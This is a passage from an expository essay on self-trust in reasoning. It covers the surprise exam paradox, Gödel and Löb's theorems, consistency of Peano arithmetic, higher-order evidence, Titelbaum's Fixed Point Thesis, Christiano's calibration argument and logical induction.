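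2. On Thursday evening, it would find a proof that the exam is on Friday. By adding a line or two to the proof in step 1, it would also find one that the exam is on Thursday, because anything follows from a contradiction.
3. Since the program would have proofs of two different days, the teacher's promise would hold even if the exam were on Friday.
4. The announcement would then be true with an exam on Friday, although PA had proved that this is impossible. If everything PA proves is true, this cannot happen.

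PA can still rule out Friday by calculating everything the program will find, but the proof is long, as with the finite consistency statements Con_n(T), and needs about N symbols or more. So the teacher can truthfully make this announcement to a program with any search limit, as long as he knows the limit and gives the exam before Friday.

### Whether Ruth may believe her teacher

Ruth is not a program, and she may be unable to say which step of her argument is wrong. If she trusts the teacher and also finds each step convincing, she has an unreconciled belief. Whether she may keep believing the teacher depends on what the argument assumes besides the announcement.

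Chow sets out a version of the paradox by Sorensen for a two-day week. It assumes that people can know only truths, that Ruth knows all logical truths, and that she knows whatever follows from what she knows. It also assumes that, on the evening before the first day, she knows that she will still know the announcement on the evening before the second. These assumptions lead to a contradiction. Chow thinks pointing this out is enough to resolve the paradox, whichever assumption one rejects. But Ruth wants to know whether to prepare for an exam, so it matters to her whether she should reject the announcement.

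The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that Ruth's argument refutes only the assumption that she knows the announcement is true. In his view, she does not know this, and an exam on any day could surprise her. Paul Weiss had reached the same conclusion by claiming that statements about free future actions are not yet true or false, but Quine did not want to give up classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that students do seem to learn something from such announcements, just as they do when a teacher tells them which topics he will cover.

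Robert Binkley argued that Ruth should not even believe the announcement. If there had been no exam by Thursday evening, the announcement would amount to "the exam is tomorrow and you do not believe it", which she could not rationally believe. She can foresee this on Sunday, and Binkley thought that people should adopt the beliefs they expect to have later if they will not forget anything. His argument is weak because the teacher will probably have given the exam by Thursday evening, so Ruth does not expect to be in that position and has no reason to adopt the beliefs she would have in it.

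In Sorensen's own solution, Ruth can know on Sunday that the announcement is true and lose that knowledge later. He treats the announcement as equivalent to five blindspots joined by "or": the exam is on Monday and she does not know it beforehand, or it is on Tuesday and she does not know it beforehand, and so on. She can know this as long as several days remain. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, only the Friday blindspot is left, so she can no longer know that the announcement is true, even though she has forgotten nothing and the teacher has given no new sign of being unreliable. A Friday exam could therefore surprise her, so her argument fails at its first step.

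Kritchman and Raz reached the opposite conclusion about Friday because their students keep the announcement as a premise all week. Sorensen's account seems closer to how people reason. On Thursday evening, Ruth would wonder whether the teacher had changed his mind, whereas the axioms of a formal theory stay fixed.

Chow describes another puzzle by Sorensen that tests these solutions. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line so that each can see the backs of those before him in the alphabet. The teacher puts a gold star on one back and silver stars on the rest. He announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam and will not know he has the star until they break the line. The students argue that Eric cannot have the gold star, because he would see four silver stars and know he had the gold one. Don then cannot have it either, and so on.

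Nobody in the line needs to remember anything or predict what anyone will do, so the fault cannot lie only in assumptions about memory or the future. Blindspots still explain this case, because whether a statement is a blindspot depends on the person. If Eric sees four silver stars, he cannot know that the announcement is true, but Art can.

### Expecting a surprise

Credences make it easier to see how Ruth could believe the announcement on Sunday and doubt it on Thursday. Kim and Vasudevan, in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, define a surprise exam as one held on a day when the student expects not to have it. This is stronger than merely not expecting it. People don't expect a fair coin to land heads, but they are not surprised when it does.

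An exam counts as a surprise if, the day before, Ruth is at least α confident that there will be no exam the next day. She accepts the announcement if she is at least β confident that she will have a surprise exam. Both α and β must be more than one half. Kim and Vasudevan prove that Ruth's credences can meet both standards in a course of N days if and only if β is no greater than 1 − αᴺ.

She can therefore never be certain of a surprise exam. If she were certain on Sunday, updating her credences in the standard way would leave her certain on Thursday evening, and every step of the elimination would work. In a one-day course, she cannot even think a surprise exam more likely than not, because 1 − α is less than one half. This fits the fact that she cannot know the announcement about tomorrow.

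With five days and α at 0.75, β can be as high as about 0.76. Ruth's credences for an exam on each day from Monday to Friday would then be about 0.25, 0.19, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.08, leaving 0.24 for no exam. Each evening from Sunday to Thursday, if there had been no exam yet, she would be 75 per cent confident that there would be none the next day. Yet on Sunday she would also be 76 per cent confident that there would be an exam during the week.

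Stricter standards require a course longer than five days. If α and β are both 0.95, it must last at least 59 days. Kim and Vasudevan use this dependence on N to explain why such announcements seem easier to accept when the course is longer.

They compare the puzzle to the preface paradox. Ruth believes of each day that the exam will not be on that day, and also believes that one of these beliefs is false, as she does with the claims in her book. The same formula applies, with 300 claims in place of N days and 0.99 in place of α.

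However, her evidence for the two sets of beliefs differs. Each claim in the book rests on a document, while her only reason for thinking that the exam will not be on Tuesday may be that it could be on so many other days. That is more like her reason for thinking that a lottery ticket will lose. Anyone who agrees with Littlejohn that statistical evidence alone cannot support full belief will deny that she should believe, for each day, that the exam will not be on that day.

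She does not need those beliefs to accept the teacher's original announcement, which was only that she would not know the day in advance. Kim and Vasudevan discuss credences that the philosopher Ned Hall proposed for a student in this position: 0.31 for each of the first three days, 0.062 for Thursday, 0.007 for Friday and 0.001 for no exam. Hall set the threshold for belief at 0.99. With these credences, Ruth would never be confident enough the evening before to believe that the exam was the next day, but on Sunday she is 99.9 per cent confident that there will be an exam. So she can rationally believe the announcement.

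She can do this without working out these figures. She has good evidence that teachers who make such announcements usually keep their word, and much weaker evidence that she would still believe this one if Thursday passed without an exam. Her argument depends on both claims, so she has more reason to doubt it than to doubt the teacher, even if she cannot say which step is wrong. If Thursday does pass without an exam, then on Hall's figures her credence in a Friday exam will be 0.875, which is too low for full belief but high enough that she should study that evening.

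## Self-trust without proof, and the evidence that defeats it

Ruth adds up the weavers' wages with ordinary arithmetic and assumes that it will never lead her to a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. She also relies on her memory and her ability to follow an argument, without proof that either is reliable. What entitles her to rely on reasoning she cannot certify, and what evidence should make her stop?

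### The dilemma of arithmetical akrasia

Philosophers use the Greek word akrasia for acting against one's own judgement. In epistemic akrasia, a person holds a belief that she considers irrational. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, describes a similar failing in logic, where someone relies on a principle that her own theory does not endorse. An example is an intuitionist who proves results about her own logic using "A or not A", a general principle that intuitionists reject.

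Andersen argues that Gödel's theorem puts everyone who uses PA in a milder version of this position. Anyone who uses PA to tell truths from falsehoods relies on its consistency, which PA does not prove. She can add Con(PA) as an axiom, but then she relies on the consistency of the larger theory, and so on. Andersen calls her choice the dilemma of arithmetical akrasia:

- She can be agnostic about whether PA is consistent, which would be very odd for someone who relies on it.
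- She can accept that she is committed to something her theory cannot prove, however often she extends the theory.

The second option is less serious than the intuitionist's problem. PA does not reject Con(PA), so she can accept both without contradicting herself. She is epistemically akratic only if she also thinks that she should not believe Con(PA). Andersen sketches an argument in which she does think this:

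1. She believes PA, because it is indispensable.
2. She believes Con(PA), because PA's success would otherwise be a miracle.
3. She believes that Con(PA) is a logical principle, having no reason to think otherwise.
4. She believes that PA does not prove Con(PA), because of Gödel's theorem.
5. She believes that it is permissible to believe a logical principle only if PA proves it.
6. So she believes Con(PA) and also believes that it is forbidden to believe Con(PA).
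7. So she is epistemically akratic.

Andersen suggests rejecting premise 3, premise 5 or both. Denying that Con(PA) is a logical principle doesn't help much, because someone could extend the rule in premise 5 to all arithmetical sentences, and the problem would return.

It is better to reject the rule itself. Andersen points out that the rule is impossible to satisfy, since every consistent theory as strong as PA leaves some truths unproved. Provability in PA also can't explain why anyone should believe PA's axioms, since the axioms of any theory, even a foolish one, have one-line proofs in that theory. The reason to believe PA's axioms must come from elsewhere, and it may also support Con(PA). Andersen proposes instead the ideal that a person's commitments should match what her practice of reasoning can justify. By that standard, the second option is acceptable as long as something justifies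 Con(PA).

### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its consistency

One possible justification is that Ruth committed herself to Con(PA) when she accepted PA. This is an instance of what the philosopher Walter Dean calls the implicit commitment thesis, that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory also commits herself to some sentences that the axioms do not prove. The main candidates have the form "if PA proves A, then A". Con(PA) is the case where A is a contradiction.

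The simplest argument for the thesis is that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so everything it proves is true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument depends on a disputed theory of truth, and that the commitment would then come from that theory as well as from PA. He argues from doubt instead. A person is mathematically certain of a sentence, in his sense, if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist do not count. His argument runs as follows:

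1. Suppose Ruth is mathematically certain of some axioms but has mathematical grounds for doubting "if the axioms prove A, then A".
2. These grounds must make it plausible that the axioms prove A and that A is false.
3. In that case at least one axiom would be false, so the same grounds would give her a reason to doubt the axioms.
4. She has no such reason, so she cannot have those grounds.

The argument requires Ruth to know the theory under a description that lets her recognise its axioms as ones she accepts. Feferman's description, which includes an axiom only if it is consistent with the earlier ones, would not meet this requirement.

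Brauer's example of a theory that deserves mathematical certainty is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few simple axioms about addition and multiplication but no induction. He doubts that his argument extends to theories that are only well supported. If justification always passed from axioms to whatever they prove, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because they would then also be justified in believing that 0 = 1. Yet people seem to have had good reasons for believing theories that turned out to be inconsistent. The argument is therefore least useful to people who are unsure whether their axioms are certain, though they are the most likely to want it.

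Dean rejects the thesis because he thinks a person's reason for accepting a theory can be coherent without extending to anything the theory leaves unproved. One of his examples comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA captures exactly the truths that people can see directly from the concept of a natural number. He thinks that to see that Con(PA) is true, people also have to understand it as a statement about proofs. Someone who accepts PA only for Isaacson's reason has therefore not committed herself to Con(PA). Brauer concedes that this refutes the fully general thesis but defends a slightly weaker version that he thinks is enough for agents like us.

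Nicolai and Piazza try to reconcile the two sides in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*. They argue that accepting a theory brings a fixed set of further commitments, which state minimal requirements for the theory to be sound. These commitments are compatible with Isaacson's view because they use the word "true", which is not part of the language of arithmetic, and adding them to PA yields no new arithmetical theorems. Colclough (2024) develops a similar reconciliation, but doubts that the commitments about truth are the same for everyone. However, commitments of this kind do not include Con(PA), the sentence Ruth wanted to justify, because it is an arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove.

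Ruth may not need the thesis. She can argue that PA's axioms are true and therefore consistent, which is a good argument for Con(PA) whether or not that conclusion was already implicit in accepting PA. Isaacson need not object, since he denies only that the concept of number is enough to justify Con(PA). But the argument can't be stronger than her reasons for believing the axioms.

### Entitlement, stronger theories and long use

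Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that people are entitled to rely on some claims without evidence or argument for them. Every inquiry has presuppositions, claims that one could not doubt without also doubting the point or success of the inquiry. On his account, an inquirer is entitled to trust a presupposition if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Con(PA) seems to qualify, because Ruth has no reason to think PA is inconsistent, and a proof of its consistency would need assumptions beyond PA.

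This covers more theories than Brauer's argument, but he points out that entitlement is usually taken to be weaker than justification. It lets Ruth continue doing arithmetic without giving her evidence that PA is consistent. Brauer also notes that people could still reason usefully with a theory like PA*, whose only contradictions are too long to derive. Ruth's work may therefore presuppose only that PA has no contradiction she could derive, rather than the whole of Con(PA).

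She could instead appeal to the proof of Con(PA) in standard set theory, ZFC. But she would then need a reason to trust ZFC, and proving ZFC consistent would require a stronger theory. The series of proofs has to stop at some theory that she accepts for other reasons. Each proof may also start from assumptions more doubtful than its conclusion. Brauer gives the example of someone who is certain of Zermelo's set theory but not of Replacement, an extra axiom of ZFC. ZFC proves that Zermelo's theory is consistent, but a proof that uses Replacement does not make that person certain of this. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic is well founded, and that no proof adds much to the reasons for it.

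One such reason is long use without contradiction. Smith (2008) gives this reason in reply to a reader who asked whether people could prove their own reasoning consistent. No one has found a contradiction in ZFC in decades of intensive study, and Smith adds that this is unsurprising, because its designers built it to avoid the contradictions in earlier, "naive" set theories.

Gottlob Frege's system shows that a theory can be inconsistent even when nobody has yet found a contradiction in it. Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, and he published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. In the foreword he predicted that nobody would derive an obvious falsehood from his principles. In June 1902, while the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system led to a contradiction about sets, now called Russell's paradox. Frege added an appendix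 with a weaker axiom, but logicians later showed that the repaired system was also inconsistent if there are at least two objects.

Frege's system had been in print for nine years without anyone publishing a contradiction. That was weak evidence of consistency, because few people had read the book and even fewer had tried to prove anything with the system. Russell's derivation is short, so many active users would probably have found it sooner. Frege also had a specific reason for caution, since he had written in the same foreword that he expected anyone to dispute only Basic Law V, the axiom responsible for the contradiction. PA's long and varied use is much stronger evidence of consistency.

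### Trusting one's own faculties

Ruth must rely on her own faculties to use any of these reasons. She has to remember what she read about PA's history and follow the argument that true sentences cannot contradict one another. If she tests her memory, she must remember the results.

Richard Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) that any defence of our most basic faculties and methods will use some of those same faculties and methods, so inquiry always involves an element of trust. He thinks a person may trust her opinions without first proving she is reliable, and should trust them most when she is confident of them and they would survive her own careful criticism. What she learns about her record, or about the opinions of others, can undermine this trust.

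In *Self-Trust* (1997), Keith Lehrer tries to show that self-trust can support itself. He starts from a principle that each person can accept about herself, roughly that she is worthy of her own trust in what she accepts when she is trying to accept only truths. If Ruth accepts this principle and also accepts that the railway came in 1850, her trustworthiness gives her a reason to accept that date. The principle also applies to itself, because she accepts it too. Lehrer compares it to the keystone of an arch, which holds up the other stones and is held up by them.

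The obvious objection is that this argument is circular. A fortune-teller could use her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable, and then trust the answer. Lehrer admits the circularity, but says he offers the principle to explain why a person's acceptances are reasonable, not as a proof for sceptics. This is a fair defence against the charge that he has tried to prove too much, but the fortune-teller can give a similar explanation for trusting her ball. The difference between Ruth and the fortune-teller must come from the rest of what they know, for example that the ball's predictions usually fail.

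Foley's view is easier to defend because he does not treat the circle as evidence of reliability. His view lets both Ruth and the fortune-teller begin by trusting themselves, but the fortune-teller then has to explain her failed predictions, which she can notice with her ordinary sight and memory. Circular tests are useful because a faculty can produce evidence against itself. If Ruth counts a column of wages three times and gets three different totals, she has good reason to distrust her counting, but getting the same total each time would not rule out a mistake she keeps making.

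Löb's theorem does not restrict either philosopher's kind of self-trust, because Ruth can trust her reasoning and still expect it to go wrong sometimes, as she does in the preface to her book.

### The sleepy detective

The philosopher Sophie Horowitz describes a detective, Sam, who stays up all night studying codes, photographs and letters to identify a jewel thief. He knows that the evidence strongly supports the guilt of one suspect, and he correctly concludes that it points to Lucy. His partner, Alex, tells him over the phone that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times, and that he is almost always wrong on such occasions about what the evidence supports. Sam has good reason to believe her.

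Alex has told Sam nothing about Lucy. Her remark is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned or what his evidence supports. In this case it is misleading, because Sam made no mistake tonight. Philosophers disagree about what he should now believe:

| Response | "Lucy is the thief" | "My evidence supports this" |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Stay confident | Stay confident |
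| Conciliatory | Become less confident | Become less confident |
| Level-splitting | Stay confident | Reject |

The main argument for the steadfast response is that Sam was right about the evidence. The codes and letters still support Lucy's guilt as strongly as they did before he phoned Alex. But he would feel just as sure if he had made one of his usual mistakes, so if he ignores Alex because he is sure, he will also ignore her on the other nine nights.

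The conciliatory response starts from Sam's own point of view. He trusts Alex and has nothing to set against her report except the reasoning it calls into question. But this response requires him to give up a correct conclusion that he reached by good reasoning. It can also undermine itself, as Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* illustrates with the case of Adam Elga, who argued that people should move towards the opinions of equally good reasoners who disagree with them. Many equally good philosophers disagreed with Elga about this, so his view seemed to require him to abandon it. Elga replied that his rule applies to every subject except itself.

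Level-splitters hold that Sam faces two questions and may have different evidence about each. A second example makes this view more attractive. Beth correctly deduces the conclusion of a long proof from premises she rationally believes, but she also knows that people often make mistakes in proofs of this length. According to level-splitters, she may stay confident of the conclusion and also believe that her evidence does not support it.

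But Sam would then have to say, "Lucy is the thief, but my evidence doesn't support that." He would have to regard his belief as a lucky guess, although the evidence is his only source of information about the thief. A weaker description is easier to accept in Beth's case. She could be fairly confident of the conclusion and slightly less sure that the proof works, because she might have some other reason to think the conclusion true.

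### The Akratic Principle

The steadfast and conciliatory responses are both consistent with what Titelbaum calls the Akratic Principle, which says that it is never rational to hold an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in one's current situation. The principle rules out the combination without specifying which part Sam should change. Titelbaum supports it with Richard Feldman's point that someone who violated it could soon come to believe something of the form "p, but it is irrational for me to believe p", which sounds as absurd as Moore's sentences about going to the pictures.

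Brian Weatherson opposes the principle with an example about action. Frances correctly believes that she should lie to prevent a murder, but brilliant Kantian professors give her strong reasons to think that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then comes to her door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks she should both lie and believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason Frances has to believe her professors is also a reason to act as they advise. If their expertise is enough to change what she should believe about lying, it is hard to see why it would not also affect what it is rational for her to do.

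Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, also defend a rule of this kind against level-splitting. Their version forbids believing something based on one's evidence while believing that this evidence does not support it.

### Titelbaum's thesis

Titelbaum argues that the Akratic Principle has a surprising consequence, which he calls the Fixed Point Thesis, that mistakes about what rationality requires are mistakes of rationality. People can rationally hold many false beliefs, such as those based on a forged ledger, but according to Titelbaum they can never rationally hold a false belief about which attitudes are rational in which situations. The thesis covers only truths knowable without observation, so Sam could rationally be wrong about how much he had slept.

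In his first argument, he supposes that someone's situation requires a certain belief, but that it would also be rational for her to think this belief forbidden. If she holds the belief, she is akratic, and if she doesn't, she lacks a belief that her situation requires. Neither state is rational, so it cannot have been rational for her to think the belief forbidden.

A second argument explains why evidence cannot make such a mistake rational. Suppose a rule of rationality required people to believe whatever they are told. Someone then tells Ruth, "It is irrational to believe anything you are told." She should believe this under the rule, but the statement implies that she should not. To avoid this result, the rule needs an exception for testimony that contradicts it.

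That exception is still too narrow. Suppose Ruth sees that she has hands, and somebody tells her, "Either it is irrational to believe anything you are told, or you have no hands." This sentence does not contradict the rule about testimony, so she should believe it. Since she can see her hands, she can infer that it is irrational to believe anything she is told, and the problem returns. Titelbaum concludes that the exception must cover every claim that contradicts a truth about what rationality requires. There may be some evidence for such a claim, but the total evidence will never make it rational to believe.

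The thesis favours the steadfast response. Titelbaum's example is Greg, who correctly works out that his evidence implies a certain answer to an arithmetic problem. Ben, who is equally good at arithmetic, gets a different answer. If Greg should give way a little to Ben, it seems he should give way completely to a thousand mathematicians who all say that the evidence implies the opposite. But he would then falsely believe that his original evidence required the wrong answer, which the thesis rules out. Titelbaum therefore argues that Greg would make a rational mistake by giving up his answer, even if all those experts disagreed with him.

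He admits that this feels "preposterous". That might be a reason to give up the Akratic Principle, but Titelbaum points out that conciliatory views need the principle too. Without it, they cannot explain why it would be wrong for Greg to agree with the experts about what his evidence supports but keep his own answer. Titelbaum also allows that Greg may be in a rational dilemma, where every available combination of beliefs has some flaw. Greg would then be making a mistake whether or not he gave way.

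Greg may also wonder how he can know that he is the one who calculated correctly. Titelbaum answers that his conclusion applies to whoever got the answer right, and isn't meant to help people find out who that was. This is a coherent standard for judging Greg's beliefs afterward, but it gives him little help in deciding what to do. In Carr's terms, Titelbaum may have described an ideal "ought", while the conciliatory response is guidance for a bounded reasoner who can't tell whether she has met that ideal.

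In a 2021 talk to the University of St Andrews' *Epistemology Seminar*, Andersen presented logical akrasia as a challenge to the Fixed Point Thesis. But the seven-step argument does not refute the thesis. Ruth is akratic in the argument only if she believes it is wrong to believe a logical principle that PA does not prove. If that rule is false, Titelbaum can say she was already making a rational mistake in accepting it.

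### When a consistency check is unreliable

Suppose Ruth spends an evening comparing the forty dated claims in one chapter of her book. She finds no contradiction and concludes that the chapter is consistent. The next day, a colleague tells her that over the past year he tested her by slipping a contradiction into each of ten draft chapters she was checking, and that she missed six. In fact, last night's chapter is consistent, and she checked it without making a mistake.

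On the steadfast response, she should remain as sure as she was last night, because her check was sound. On the level-splitting response, she may remain sure that the chapter is consistent while thinking her check does not support that belief. But she could then no longer explain her confidence, because the check was her main reason for it.

The conciliatory response is more plausible here. Passing a check that misses many contradictions is still weak evidence of consistency. Suppose she was 80 per cent confident that the chapter was consistent before she checked it. If she thought she caught nine contradictions in ten, finding none should have raised her confidence to about 98 per cent. If she catches only four in ten, it should be about 87 per cent. If full belief requires 95 per cent confidence, she should stop fully believing that the chapter is consistent, but she should still be more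 confident of it than she was before the check.

Titelbaum's thesis does not clearly forbid this. "I miss six contradictions in ten" is a claim about Ruth's abilities, not about what rationality requires. He also allows that rationality may require people to accept only those logical facts that are obvious or accessible enough to them. The conflict among Ruth's three old beliefs about Hale was obvious enough once she put them side by side. The consistency of forty claims may not be obvious enough, and in that case she was never required to believe that they are consistent.

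She can still believe each of the forty claims while suspending judgement on whether they are all consistent. The test showed that she is bad at comparing claims with one another, but she believes each claim on the basis of a document, and the test gave her no reason to think that she misreads documents. Her position is not akratic, because she does not believe any claim that she thinks her evidence fails to support.

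The news would matter more for a belief she had reached by the kind of reasoning the news was about. If the colleague had shown that she often makes mistakes in long additions, she should become less confident of the total she calculated for ten years of wages. Sam is in this position, because his belief about Lucy depends on the reasoning he did that night, which Alex criticised.

### Lacking a proof of reliability

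Before her colleague tested her, Ruth had no proof that her checks were reliable, but that alone gave her no reason to distrust them. The test gave her one by showing that she had missed contradictions.

The lack of a proof is evidence of unreliability only if a reliable reasoner would probably have had one. For example, if every competent bookkeeper in a town holds a certificate and the mill's clerk has none, that is a reason to doubt his ledger. But PA's failure to prove its own consistency is no reason to doubt PA, because by Gödel's theorem it would prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent.

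Smith similarly thinks that people might need a proof of ZFC's consistency if they had good grounds for suspecting a contradiction, but that they have no such grounds. He calls doubting ZFC just because it cannot prove its own consistency "mere idle skepticism". He adds that doubts about consistency do not automatically extend to particular inferences, since one convincing argument is enough to show that some claims conflict. So Ruth can be certain that the three dates about Hale conflict even if she is unsure whether all her principles of reasoning are consistent.

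A person can also have reason to doubt a theory in which nobody has found a contradiction. One of its axioms may seem less obvious than the others, as Basic Law V did to Frege, or the theory may closely resemble one that failed. Such reasons should make the person rely on the theory more cautiously.

Frege never had a proof that his system was consistent. Russell's letter contained a derivation of a contradiction that Frege could check himself, so he did not have to decide how far to trust Russell or how reliable his own earlier reasoning had been. He replied within a week and accepted that the contradiction was real.

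## Degrees of confidence in one's own consistency

Frege had no proof that his system was consistent, but he could still have had some degree of confidence that it was. Perhaps a reasoner who cannot prove her own consistency can at least be 99 per cent sure of it. Ruth can easily be that sure that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, because she can judge it by its axioms and its long record. It is harder for a reasoner whose confidence comes from the same reasoning she is judging. Smullyan's type 4 reasoner became inconsistent on the island by fully believing in her own consistency, and being nearly sure of it might be just as dangerous.

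### Believing oneself to be well calibrated

The computer scientist Paul Christiano raised this question in a post called *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He imagines a program that bases its decisions on a deduction engine, a component that proves mathematical statements. Running the engine takes energy, so the program considers replacing it with one that evaluates statements more or less at random, and it needs a reason to keep the original.

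Suppose the program will have to open one of two boxes, one of which is deadly. The engine is useful for this choice if box A is better whenever the engine proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, the engine can prove that this condition holds only if it also proves that box A is better, whatever the boxes contain.

A commenter replied that the program does not need the conditional, because it can deduce that random choices will usually turn out badly and keep the engine for that reason. But the program must also expect that keeping the engine will turn out better. It could find out by running the engine on the boxes in advance, but that would use the energy it was trying to save.

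Christiano asked whether the program could trust its engine to some degree instead. A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the statements to which she gives a credence of 0.9 are true. To define what it is to believe this about oneself, he takes a statement A, a time t and a probability p, and compares two claims:

- S1: at t, I give A a credence of p.
- S2: at t, I give A a credence of p, and A is true.

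A reasoner believes that she will be well calibrated about a claim A if, for every p, her present credence that she will have credence p in A and that A is true equals p times her present credence that she will have credence p in A. Suppose Ruth plans to add up the weavers' wages tomorrow, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will then be 90 per cent confident that the total was over £1,000. If she believes she will be well calibrated, her present credence that she will be 90 per cent confident and also right should be 36 per cent, which is 90 per cent of 40 per cent.

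Christiano argues that a reasoner who can follow complicated arguments cannot believe this about every statement:

1. Let p be 1. Her credence in S2 must then equal her credence in S1.
2. S1 could be true without S2 only if she were certain of A at t and A were false. She therefore gives this possibility a credence of 0, so she is certain that if she is certain of A at t, then A is true.
3. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, with certainty at t in place of provability. If she has enough time before t, she can go through Löb's proof and become certain of A.
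4. Since A could be any statement, she would become certain that 1 + 1 = 3.

He adds "(I think)" to the third step. Some caution is reasonable, because Löb's proof depends on the derivability conditions. Here those conditions would require the reasoner to be certain that by t she will have drawn the simple consequences of what she is certain of, and that she will know she has drawn them, but Ruth is not certain of either.

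The argument rules out a belief in exact calibration, but not 99 per cent confidence that one's certainties are true. Christiano therefore suggests a weaker condition, under which the credence in S2 need only be between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times the credence in S1. Step 2 then makes the reasoner only 99 per cent confident of the conditional, and Löb's proof no longer works as it stands. He leaves open whether the weaker condition also leads to a contradiction. A comment under the post suggests that it may be enough never to give any statement a credence of 1.

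Neither change works for every statement. The diagonal lemma lets us construct a statement A that says "at t, my credence in A will be below 0.5". Suppose the reasoner understands A and knows that at t she will write down her credence in it to two decimal places.

- If that credence is below 0.5, A will be true. S1 and S2 then amount to the same claim, so she must give them the same credence. But the weaker condition limits her credence in S2 to less than 0.51 times her credence in S1, so both must be 0.
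- If it is 0.5 or more, A will be false, so she gives S2 a credence of 0. The condition requires at least 0.49 times her credence in S1, so that must be 0 too.

She would have to be certain that she will not write down any credence. A little uncertainty about what A means does not help. If she allows a 1 per cent chance that she has misunderstood A, her credences in S1 for all the values of p can add up to only about 2 per cent. She can still believe she is well calibrated about the weavers' wages, but not about every statement she can formulate.

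### Uncertainty about logic

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe a reasoner who is still working out the consequences of what she knows. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, illustrates this with someone trying to predict a computer's output. She may be uncertain because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and she has not done the calculation. Thinking longer can resolve only the second uncertainty.

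The laws of probability allow only the first kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is 7. Since every statement implies every mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has calculated nothing. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

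A reasoner who is coherent in this sense and gives probability 1 to everything PA proves can still give Con(PA) a probability of 0.99. But she must be certain from the start that PA has no proof of a contradiction in a thousand symbols, or in a trillion, because PA proves each of these claims. Searching for a contradiction and finding none could therefore never make her more confident of Con(PA).

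It is also hard to say what her probabilities would be. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show a conflict between two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on probabilities for scientific reasoning. The language should be rich enough for science, so it should include arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computer.

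In an older framework by Gaifman and Snir, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has it. If PA is consistent, this rule makes the reasoner certain that it is. PA can then refute, for each n, the claim that some number from 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction, so each of these claims has probability 0, and so does the limit. She is certain of every other truth of arithmetic for similar reasons. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no such formula can define her probabilities, and no program can compute them.

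Mercier and colleagues then drop this requirement and ask only that theorems have a probability of 1 and that the probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add up. A program can approach some probabilities of this kind by producing a series of estimates that eventually converges, but no one ever knows how close the latest estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such probabilities are as useless to finite beings as ones that arithmetic cannot define, and that no probabilities that meet the weaker requirements are computable.

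### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* drops the demand for coherence at every moment. It treats each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Prices can change every day. The definition uses the following terms:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list everything PA proves in n characters or fewer.
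- A trader sees all the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. She is efficiently computable if the time she needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Her orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so they cannot jump from buying to selling at an exact price.
- A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much she could lose but no limit to how much she could gain. What she could lose or gain depends on which sentences are true, and every assignment of truth values that propositional logic allows, given the theorems published so far, counts as possible.

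A series of prices is a logical inductor if a program can compute it and no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Until the theorem appeared on the list, she would risk losing what she had spent. After that, each share would certainly be worth a dollar, and her profit would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit without understanding the sentences. If a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents, she can buy one share of each and gain 20 cents whichever is true.

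Similarly, a traditional argument for the laws of probability shows that someone with incoherent credences would accept a set of bets on which she is bound to lose. But a bookmaker could also find such bets by doing a calculation that she has not done, so only someone who knew every logical truth could avoid them all. Logical induction requires only that efficient traders who risk a limited amount cannot exploit her.

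The paper gives an algorithm for computing such prices. Each day it combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single firm. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with price, so between a price at which the firm buys a share and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

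### Confidence in short proofs and in all proofs

Let T be a consistent theory that can represent every computable function, as PA can, and consider a logical inductor that learns from T's theorems. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's confidence on day n that T has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer tends to 1 as n grows. The same holds with f(n) symbols in place of n, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. So for each f, from some day on, the inductor is always more than 99 per cent confident of that day's statement, even if f grows too fast for any search to have covered all proofs of that length.

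This happens because T proves each of these statements, and a trader can write them down quickly even if their proofs are enormous. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, she could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the difference. She would have to wait a very long time, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

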